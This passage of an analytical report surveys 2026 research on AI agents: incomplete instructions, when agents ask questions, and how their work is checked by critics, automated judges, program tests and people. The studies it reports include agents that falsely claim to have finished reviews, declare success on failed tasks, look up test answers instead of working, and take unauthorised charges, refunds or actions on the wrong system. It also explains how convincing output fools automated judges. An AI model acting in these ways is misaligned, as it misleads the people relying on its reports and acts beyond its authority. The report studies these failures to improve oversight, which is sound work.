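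Pu and colleagues tested a wider range of work, using 285 incomplete requests drawn from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work; and SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of software repairs. Their figures in the table are averages across models, and a task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Experiment | Incomplete requests | Full information | Reduced information | With questions |
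|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asking What Matters* | 700 | 43.8% | 23.7% | 36.8% (separate set of 500) |
| *LHAW*: MCP-Atlas | 100 | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| *LHAW*: TheAgentCompany | 85 | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| *LHAW*: SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 91% | 73% | 79% |

Asking questions let agents recover 56% of the success they lost to missing details on MCP-Atlas, but only 19% on TheAgentCompany. The size of the loss is less informative because it depends on how many of the removed details were essential. Pu and colleagues set that proportion themselves, by sorting the requests according to whether agents could succeed without the missing detail and then choosing how many of each kind to include. Half of the MCP-Atlas requests lacked something essential, compared with 31 of the 100 on SWE-Bench Pro.

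Describing a detail vaguely can be worse than leaving it out. On office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 29.6% of requests that omitted a detail and 19.2% of those that replaced it with a vague phrase, such as "the file" for a file name. Pu and colleagues suggest that a vague phrase encourages a confident guess, while a missing detail is easier to notice.

### Finishing the wrong job

An agent can also finish its work without realising that its instructions were incomplete. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models in four scaffolds on 48 tasks, in 20,160 runs. Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with complete instructions, 12.5% when the goal was missing and 19.4% when they lacked context, such as which data source to trust.

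When the instructions omitted the rules about what agents must not do, agents still finished the work in 77.5% of runs, but they broke a rule in every one of those runs. This is partly because the test required agents to obey rules they hadn't been told and gave them tools that could access protected information. A new employee might have broken the same rules. Still, checking only whether the work was finished would not have revealed the violations.

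Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, but Huang and colleagues estimate that complete answers would have raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, and only from 0% to 3.2% when the rules were missing. The agents rarely asked about rules, perhaps because they had no reason to suspect there were any. Letting agents ask questions is therefore a poor substitute for stating the rules in advance.

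Success rates with complete instructions were also a poor guide to success rates with incomplete ones. The two GPT-5.6 models tested had the highest rates with complete instructions and the lowest average rates with incomplete ones.

Mistakes of this kind can be serious when agents work on live systems. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 69 kinds of software maintenance task, such as deleting old code branches or restarting a service. They wrote 32 versions of each task, varying how clearly the request identified the action and its target, and how much damage a mistake could do. Each agent changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted.

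When a request mentioned "the old one" and several objects matched, agents often chose one instead of asking. They were barely more cautious when there were signs that a mistake could affect a shared or live system. The study's percentages don't apply to everyday use, because only two of every 32 versions of the instructions fully specified both the action and its target, and the researchers had turned off the approval prompts that normally let a person stop a bad action.

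### When to ask

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents know when they need help. Their 300 software and database tasks contain 1,131 gaps that only a person can fill. In one task, the agent has to count the "quick pit stops" in motor races without being told what "quick" means.

When given all the information, four leading models solved 86–91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide what to ask, they solved 5–39%. On the software tasks, success fell from 67–85% to 1–9%.

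Much of this collapse follows from the number of gaps in each task, although Trinh and colleagues attribute it to poor judgement. Each task has about four gaps, and an agent that misses any of them fails. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model on the database tasks, resolved 61% of the gaps in them. If its chances on each gap were independent, it would fill all four in 14% of attempts, and would do so at least once in three attempts on 36% of tasks, close to its actual success rate of 39%.

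An answer also helps less if it comes late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this by supplying the missing information at fixed points in 84 tasks with incomplete instructions, over more than 6,000 runs. On MCP-Atlas, agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through solved 78% of tasks in at least one of three attempts, compared with 80% for agents that knew it from the start. Agents that learned it 30% of the way through solved 50%, and the information no longer helped after the 70% point.

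Information about which data to use had a smaller effect. Agents solved 46% of tasks when they received it a tenth of the way through, 36% when they received it halfway, and 33% when they never received it. Gulati and colleagues conclude that this information stays useful until about halfway, but the sample is so small that the three-point difference between receiving it halfway and never receiving it could easily be due to chance.

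The researchers also ran 300 sessions in which agents could ask whenever they liked. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through on average, and Claude's came halfway through, which is too late for a question about the goal.

An agent can't ask about every gap in its instructions at the start, because some appear only during the work. On HiL-Bench's database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found only 11% of the gaps when it could read the request but not look at the database. An agent would probably do best to look around briefly, settle any doubt about the goal, and ask about other gaps as it finds them.

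### A study in which vagueness hardly mattered

*From Simple to Impossible* (Lovin and Wallsten, 2025), a study by the Technology Policy Institute, a research organisation in Washington, seems to contradict these results. Lovin and Wallsten asked agents based on six models to collect data on broadband coverage in Iowa from a US government website. They ran each request 25 times per model, but one model was no longer available for the last request.

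| Request | Complete success |
|---|---|
| Click the "Download" button and get the latest fibre data | 52% |
| Get the latest fibre data | 46% |
| Get all the fibre data | 0% |
| Get the data needed to count locations that gained fibre each year from December 2022 to December 2024 | 0% |

In a statistical analysis of the first two requests, success was 8.6 percentage points lower with vaguer wording, but the difference was not statistically significant. Whether a task required several years of data or an analysis had large effects on agents' chances of making any progress. Lovin and Wallsten conclude that task complexity affects success but that the specificity of the instructions has little effect.

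However, the main difference between the two requests was that the vaguer one didn't mention the "Download" button. It still named the website, the data and the state. An agent can find a button by looking, so this kind of gap should do the least harm. The estimate is also imprecise, and is compatible with anything from a loss of about 22 points to a gain of about five.

Vague wording may explain part of the effect that the study attributes to complexity. When asked for "all the fiber data", no agent collected every release, and most downloaded only the latest one. When the next request gave the dates, agents downloaded all three years in 55% of runs on average. The dates probably helped, though the two tasks aren't identical, because "all" covers more than three releases. The 8.6-point estimate doesn't include this effect, because it comes only from the first two requests.

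Complexity was still an obstacle. Even agents that had all three years of data never completed the analysis, and one lacked the tools for it. A clearer request wouldn't have solved that problem. Similarly, the agents' lack of understanding contributed to many failures in Agents' Last Exam, even though its tasks generally specify the result.

The two sets of findings are therefore mostly compatible. Pu and colleagues and Trinh and colleagues chose tasks on which agents did reasonably well with full information, so that a drop in success would show the effect of the missing details. Lovin and Wallsten included tasks that their agents couldn't do at all, where an extra detail could make little difference to complete success. It remains unclear whether missing details or task difficulty causes more failures in ordinary work, because none of these experiments systematically varies both task difficulty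 and the completeness of the instructions.

### The cost of a question

Asking about everything would make an agent nearly as much work as doing the job oneself. Suppose an agent's guess is right with probability *q*, a wrong guess costs *L* minutes to repair, and a question costs the user *c* minutes. If the answer settles the matter, asking is worthwhile when

(1 − *q*)*L* > *c*.

In the payroll example, a wrong file name might take a minute to fix, so a two-minute question about it isn't worth asking. If the agent is 90% sure that there is no overtime rule but a mistake would take five hours to correct, guessing adds an average of 30 minutes of correction time, so a five-minute question is worthwhile.

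Pu and colleagues found that agents ask fewer questions when told that the user is busy. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same incomplete MCP-Atlas requests with different descriptions of the user. When told the user was very busy, the agent asked 124 questions over 300 runs, and access to the user raised its average partial score by 16.7 points. When told the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points. The additional questions added about half as many points per question as the first 124.

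Most tests don't reward this kind of judgement. A typical test gives one point for a correct result and nothing otherwise, with nobody available to answer questions. An agent that stops to ask gets zero, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average. Training a model on scores like these would teach it to guess. In Lovin and Wallsten's study, a run similarly ended if the agent needed more from the user than permission to continue, and two runs failed for this reason.

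A test can let the agent ask a user questions but deduct points for each one. If a question loses *d* points and a wrong guess loses one point, the agent maximizes its expected score by asking only when 1 − *q* > *d*, where *q* is the probability that its guess is right. With a penalty of 0.2, it should guess whenever it is more than 80% sure. The same threshold applies to choosing a file name and to deleting a company's database, because the test penalizes both mistakes equally. In the App Store trial, a warning that unnecessary requests for help would count against the agent may similarly have contributed to the invented phone number.

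Trinh and colleagues tried to avoid both extremes by combining precision *P*, the share of questions that address a real gap, with recall *R*, the share of gaps that the agent resolves:

Ask-F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five gaps scores 14.5%, while one that asks a single good question and guesses the other four gaps scores 33%. This measure can therefore also favour an agent that asks too little.

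The reward used for training was different: 0.3 points for a relevant question, minus 0.1 for a useless one, and a bonus at the end for the share of gaps found. Even without the bonus, asking a question raised the expected reward if it had more than a 25% chance of being relevant. A model trained on 120 tasks asked better questions and solved more of the 30 tasks held back for testing. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa.

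*CLEAT* (2026) describes another agent trained to ask for clarification. The agent asked for it on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across vague and complete instructions, it correctly judged whether to ask 84% of the time. Some other methods asked at a similar rate but were much less accurate.

These results show that agents can learn to ask better questions, but Trinh and colleagues' simulated user made learning easier than it would be in practice. It replied immediately and could answer every relevant question. A real client may take a day to reply, or may not have decided what they want.

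## Experiments on checking, correction and supervision

An agent with complete instructions can still deliver bad work, so someone has to check the work before relying on it. The easiest check is to read the agent's own report. A user can also have a second model criticise the work, a program test it or a person review it. Each of these checks misses some errors, and a second model often misses the same ones as the agent.

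### The agent's own report

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running twelve models to review sets of files, such as the code of a payments service or a collection of mathematical proofs. Every set was small enough for the models to read in full. The researchers compared each agent's final report with the log of what it had opened. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else.

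In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. Of those runs, it admitted this in only a fifth, claimed to have reviewed everything in 53%, and didn't mention the gap in the other 27%. Claude Opus 5 misled the user least often, but still did so in 59% of its incomplete reviews, compared with 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Within the same model family, more capable models were no more honest.

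The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed 77%, but their users knew that someone had to look further. When an agent had read all the lines needed to spot a defect, it reported the defect 83% of the time. These figures imply that agents hadn't fully read the evidence for about four in five of the defects they missed, so the main problem was too little reading rather than poor understanding.

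Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward agents for appearing to finish, because a grader who sees only the final message can't tell whether an agent completed the review or only claimed to. OpenAI has tried to correct this by giving models impossible tasks in training and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews, although the rate might have been higher without it.

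The rates don't apply to ordinary work, because the researchers designed the file sets to demand thorough reading after simpler ones had failed to produce the behaviour reliably. Other evidence suggests that the problem isn't limited to this test. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. Among agents that explicitly state when they have finished, 75.8% of failures came with a claim of success. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' complaints, 10.3% of the reports concerned agents that misstated what they had done. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting that it had updated them all.

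*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can complete a task and still misdescribe what it saw or what its files contain. A user who relies on that description for the next task may make mistakes.

Some false claims are easy to catch automatically. A program can compare the list of files with the log and show the user which ones the agent never opened. This check takes almost no effort and would have exposed every incomplete review in the experiment, though it doesn't show whether the agent understood what it read.

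### Making the agent check again

An agent's software can also require a check before the agent delivers its result. *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 104 everyday tasks, such as researching a topic and preparing slides. After the agent finished, the same model compared the result with the original request and repaired any faults it found. The average score rose from 0.771 to 0.804, and the average time from 27.6 to 29.7 minutes.

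The check seems worthwhile, but part of the gain is probably luck. The number of tasks with a score of zero fell from nine to two, but the repair rate was only 3.9%, which would be about four tasks, so repairs can't explain the whole drop. The check also helped less when the agent had already divided the job into smaller parts, adding 1.7 points to the score and more than 15 minutes to the average time. An automated judge did the scoring, so some of the improvement may be in how complete the work looked.

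### A second model as critic

The Center for AI Safety added a separate critic to its July tests on the Remote Labor Index because the agents overrated their own work. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the result with the client's brief. The agent then revises its work until the critic accepts it or the project's budget runs out.

The Center reports that the critic improved the results and made extra spending more useful, but it gives no figures. Its earlier tests can't show the size of the gain, because the models, the software and the budgets changed at the same time.

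The critic clearly missed many problems. The Center set budgets large enough for most projects to finish, so the critic probably approved most of the work. Human judges rejected 84% of Fable 5's projects. If the critic approved even 60% of all the projects, then in at least 44% of them it approved work that a client would not have accepted.

Correct criticism can also fail to help. AI reviewers correctly and repeatedly faulted two research papers, but the papers never became good enough. Criticism is most useful when it identifies a specific fault that the agent can fix, such as a missing file, and less useful when the agent has chosen the wrong approach and would have to start again.

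### A model as the final judge

The Center also built an automated judge to replace the human evaluators. The judge opens the agent's work and the freelancer's in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the agent's version. Using work from four older agents, the Center set the judge's threshold so that it accepted about as much as people did, roughly 3%. The Center then used the judge on work from two newer models.

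| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Older agents, used to set the threshold | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The agreement on the older agents is weak evidence that the judge is accurate, because the Center chose the threshold to produce it. On the newer models, most of the judge's acceptances were wrong. If the judge scored all 240 projects, it accepted about 43 of GPT-5.5's, and people accepted at most 15 of those, so at least 28 of the 43 (65%) were mistakes. For Opus 4.8, at least 56% were mistakes.

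The judge was much more accurate at ranking the models than at scoring them. Its order had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the human order, where 1 is a perfect match. This makes it useful for tracking whether agents are improving, but less useful for close comparisons, since it put Opus 4.8 ahead of GPT-5.5 by only about two projects.

The Center thinks this is because judging such work requires the skills the agents lack. To catch GPT-5.5's fake bathroom image, for example, a judge had to open the 3D project and examine its shape. A model that can't use the design software well enough to build a bathroom probably can't use it well enough to inspect one. As agents get better at making their work look right, such a judge will accept more of their failures, so a threshold set on last year's clumsy work becomes too lenient.

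*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found a similar problem in judges that read an agent's messages. They count a confident closing message as evidence of success, and on AppWorld they also count a long, complicated series of actions. Failed runs often contain both. Simple statistical classifiers detected false success reliably within each test, so the records contain useful signs that the judges miss.

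### Inspecting the files

A judge might do better with narrower questions and access to the actual results. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues tested this in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026), using 24 investment-banking tasks. The tasks take a banker five hours on average and produce spreadsheets, presentations and reports. Each has a rubric with a median of 104 yes-or-no criteria. Two practising bankers independently marked all 2,464 criteria, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements.

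The researchers compared four automated verifiers:

- AutoRubric reads the log of the agent's actions but can't open its files.
- Archipelago, which comes from the APEX-Agents test, converts the changed files to text and reads that.
- Agent-as-a-Judge opens files but follows a fixed sequence of steps.
- Gandalf, the researchers' own system, works on a protected copy of the agent's files and decides for itself what to open and which calculations to run.

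The table shows how often each of the four disagreed with the final human verdict when all used the same model, Gemini 3 Flash. The last row comes from a separate set of 396 criteria for personal tasks, such as booking appointments and sending messages.

| What the criterion checks | Gandalf | Archipelago | Agent-as-a-Judge | AutoRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A figure matches its source | 4.8% | 5.3% | 11.8% | 5.9% |
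| Required sections and files are present | 4.9% | 7.0% | 13.6% | 7.0% |
| A calculation is right | 7.0% | 9.0% | 19.3% | 11.8% |
| The work follows accounting conventions | 10.9% | 13.0% | 23.9% | 16.2% |
| Values agree across sheets and files | 15.4% | 14.5% | 28.8% | 14.1% |
| Layout and style meet the specification | 16.1% | 16.2% | 25.0% | 17.0% |
| All banking criteria | 9.2% | 10.3% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
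| All criteria for personal tasks | 5.3% | 21.8% | 19.8% | 7.6% |

All four verifiers did best on criteria that required a particular fact, and worst on those that required tracing a value through several files or judging how a page looks. The agents' own work showed a similar pattern. On a typical task with 104 criteria, even the best verifier would get about ten wrong.

How much a verifier gains from inspecting the files and the environment depends on the type of task. On banking tasks, Gandalf, which inspects both, made only slightly fewer errors than the verifiers that read a text version of the files or a log. On personal tasks, it made a quarter as many errors as Archipelago, which reads the text version, because that version often can't show whether the agent sent a message or changed a calendar. AutoRubric, which reads the log, came close to Gandalf on these tasks, probably because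 the log records such actions.

The study compares whole systems, so its results don't isolate the effect of opening the files. Agent-as-a-Judge also opens them, but it had the highest error rate on banking. Giving Gandalf extra data tools and written guidance on banking conventions made no measurable difference to its overall accuracy. One likely reason is that many criteria stated the expected answer, so the people who wrote the rubric had already done much of the judging.

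Dücker and colleagues designed Gandalf themselves, which is a reason to be cautious about its lead. RewardKit, a similar system from another team, was about as accurate as Gandalf with three of four models and cheaper with all four. The bigger uncertainty is that the banking work came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-5, which are well behind the best models. If stronger agents make more convincing mistakes, as they did on the Remote Labor Index, these error rates may underestimate those for current work.

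A verifier's accuracy also depends on the task. Archipelago agreed with the experts on less than 90% of the banking criteria, well below its near-perfect agreement in APEX-Agents, where most results are written replies.

### Lenient and strict verifiers

With Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf accepted about 14% of the criteria that the work failed to meet and rejected about 7% of those it met. Switching to GPT-6.1 Sol cut the wrong acceptances to about 3% but raised the wrong rejections to about 16%. The study's combined measure of accuracy showed no clear change.

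The stricter version would be better for an agent that can try again, since wrong rejections then do less harm than wrong acceptances. The lenient version might suit someone who plans to read the work anyway and wants few false alarms. Users can't tell from a published accuracy figure which of the two they are getting.

Checking can also cost more than the work. The agents produced the banking files for an average of $0.60 per task. Checking each task then cost about $0.41 with Gandalf, $1.95 with Archipelago and $3.37 with AutoRubric, which reread the entire log for every criterion. All of these amounts are tiny compared with the cost of five hours of a banker's time, but they exclude the cost of writing about 100 criteria for each task. Writing those criteria makes much more sense for a test used on many models than for a report that a company needs once.

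### What program tests catch and miss

A confident message or an attractive page doesn't change the result of a program test, but the test covers only what someone thought to include. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) let agents write small software tools while solving data problems and keep them for later problems. A program checked the agents' answers. The researchers then ran 222 of the tools on hidden examples of the job each was meant to do, and 215 scored zero. Tools written by people passed all the hidden tests, so the tests were not at fault.

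The original check missed the problem because it covered only the answers, not the tools. The agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that passed only about a third of the problems, so a stronger model would probably write better tools. But the same problem can occur whenever an agent produces something people will reuse. For example, a spreadsheet can give the right total for April and the wrong one for May because the agent typed in a figure instead of a formula.

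On a desktop, a program can check facts that the screen doesn't show. *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that seemed to have saved an image from a document. The verifier found no such file on the disk and did not mark the step as finished, so the agent tried again and succeeded. In 354 runs of a mid-sized model, a verifier with access to files, web addresses and command results recognised 81% of the successful runs, compared with 67% for one that had only screenshots.

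The verifier was no better at spotting failures when it could look at files. The published scores imply that about a quarter of the runs that either version accepted had failed. The researchers reviewed 100 intermediate cases in which the two versions disagreed. The version with access to files was right in 63 and the other in 31. The file checks sometimes relied on out-of-date information or tested the wrong thing.

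These checks were most useful in a code editor and in the operating system, where the result is usually a file or a setting. They helped less with documents and presentations, where success often depends on layout. Wu and colleagues examined 83 failed runs and attributed 30% to the verifier, and about the same share to each of the parts of the system that plan and act.

A test of the final result also can't show how the agent obtained it. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran agents 21,730 times on nine tests and used a model to help search the logs from four of the tests. They found that some agents had looked up the test's answers online instead of doing the task. The agents used models from 2025 or earlier, but METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol shows that newer models cheat too.

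### Human reviewers

Experts agree well on narrow questions. The two bankers gave the same verdict on 92.1% of the criteria. If each had guessed at random while marking two thirds of the criteria as met, they would have agreed on about 55%. At least one of them was wrong on the 7.9% where they disagreed, so each made mistakes on about 4% of the criteria or slightly more, which is less than half Gandalf's error rate.

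The Remote Labor Index and METR's study of maintainers both found that people agree less on overall quality. When only one person reviews a borderline design or piece of code, the verdict therefore depends partly on who that person is.

Human review is also slow. At a minute per criterion, marking one banking task would take more than an hour and a half, about a third of the time a banker needs to do the task. A quicker reading would miss more. The bankers in the study also had a rubric and knew that checking was their job. A manager who approves many agent reports a day has neither advantage. Review is already a bottleneck in some software teams, which creates pressure to read faster.

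A reviewer who starts from the agent's summary may also overlook what it leaves out. The false claims in Smyth and colleagues' experiment would do the most harm here, because a reviewer who reads that the agent has checked every file may see no need to open them. It is safer to look at the work and the log before reading the summary.

### Why a good average is not enough

Nobody can review everything, so users need to know when they can leave an agent alone. An average success rate doesn't tell them. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each of 165 general research tasks and 26 customer service tasks. They measured how consistently an agent succeeds or fails with

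*C* = average of (2*p* − 1)²,

where *p* is the agent's success rate on one task and the average covers all tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a given task has a consistency of 1. An agent that succeeds half the time at every task has a consistency of zero.

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly on this measure. Suppose one always completes nine of ten types of request and always fails at the tenth, while the other has a 90% chance of completing any request. Both succeed 90% of the time, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second 0.64. The first agent's owner can find the type it fails at with a short trial and give those requests to a person. This doesn't work for the second agent, because its owner can't tell in advance which requests will fail, and there is a 59% chance that five trial requests in a row would all succeed.

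Consistency was low for all 15 models, and newer models were not reliably better. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy. Rewording a request without changing its meaning affected many models' success, though most handled tool faults well. The study covers only two tests, with one scaffold each, and its newest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the best.

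The results seem to conflict with METR's data, in which repeated runs of the same task usually all succeeded or all failed. METR's tasks take anywhere from minutes to many hours, so most are probably either easy or too hard for any given model. Inconsistency matters more for tasks near the limit of an agent's ability, where people are most likely to be tempted to stop checking.

An agent could make up for this by telling people when it is likely to be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues asked the agents after each task how confident they were. Newer models' stated confidence matched their average success rate more closely. But an agent that says "90%" after every task and succeeds 90% of the time would match perfectly without helping anyone choose which results to review. On the general research tasks, newer models were not clearly better at telling their successes from their failures, and some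 of the newest were worse.

The cost of failures matters too. If an agent saves *v* dollars per task, succeeds with probability *s*, and each failure costs *L* dollars, leaving it unattended pays only when

(1 − *s*)*L* < *v*.

An agent that saves $5 per refund request but makes mistakes that cost $100 each needs a success rate above 95% to save money overall. When an agent writes a draft that someone will read anyway, a failure may waste only a few minutes, and a 90% success rate is more than enough. The same agent can therefore be good at helping a human assistant but too unreliable to replace them. High reliability is also hard to establish by testing, because showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 successes in a row.

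Agents sometimes take actions they shouldn't, as well as giving wrong answers. In the customer service test, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, although the newest models broke fewer rules overall. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that had booked flights with the wrong credit card. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). That rate would differ with other tasks and permissions, but agents that occasionally take unauthorised actions need limits on what they can access, as well as someone to check their results.

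### Which results still need a person

Formal proofs need the least human checking, because Lean checks the proof and a mathematician has to check only the formal statement. In Smyth and colleagues' experiment, agents generally found errors planted in ordinary written proofs harder to detect than defects in the other file sets, so a model's approval of a written proof is weak evidence that the proof is right.

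Programs can test an agent's code, check it for known kinds of security flaws and confirm that the agent hasn't deleted any tests. People still have to decide whether the code fits the project and whether the tests cover what matters, since maintainers rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. They also have to identify false alarms, as with the AI security scan of Cloudflare's vinext.

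Automated verifiers can check that a document contains the required sections and that its figures match their sources, with error rates of about 5% in the banking study. They are less safe to rely on for checking page layout and links between files, where their error rates were 14% or more. A person also has to question the document's assumptions. In the healthcare and finance tests, some agents accepted a doubtful diagnosis and a share price in the wrong currency unit. A verifier would have caught these errors only because an expert had already written them into the rubric.

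Design depends most on people to check the work. A program can test that a file opens or that a video lasts eight minutes instead of eight seconds, and such tests would have caught some of the crudest failures on the Remote Labor Index. But a program can't tell whether a client would accept the result. In the best available evidence on automated judges, most of the newer models' work that the judges accepted was not good enough.

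Transactions are easy to check but sometimes hard to undo. A program can compare a refund with the original payment, enforce a spending limit and confirm that a booking exists in the airline's database. These checks should run before any money is transferred, because wrong amounts are a common error. Payments above the limit, purchases that can't be refunded and requests outside the written rules still need a person's approval in advance.
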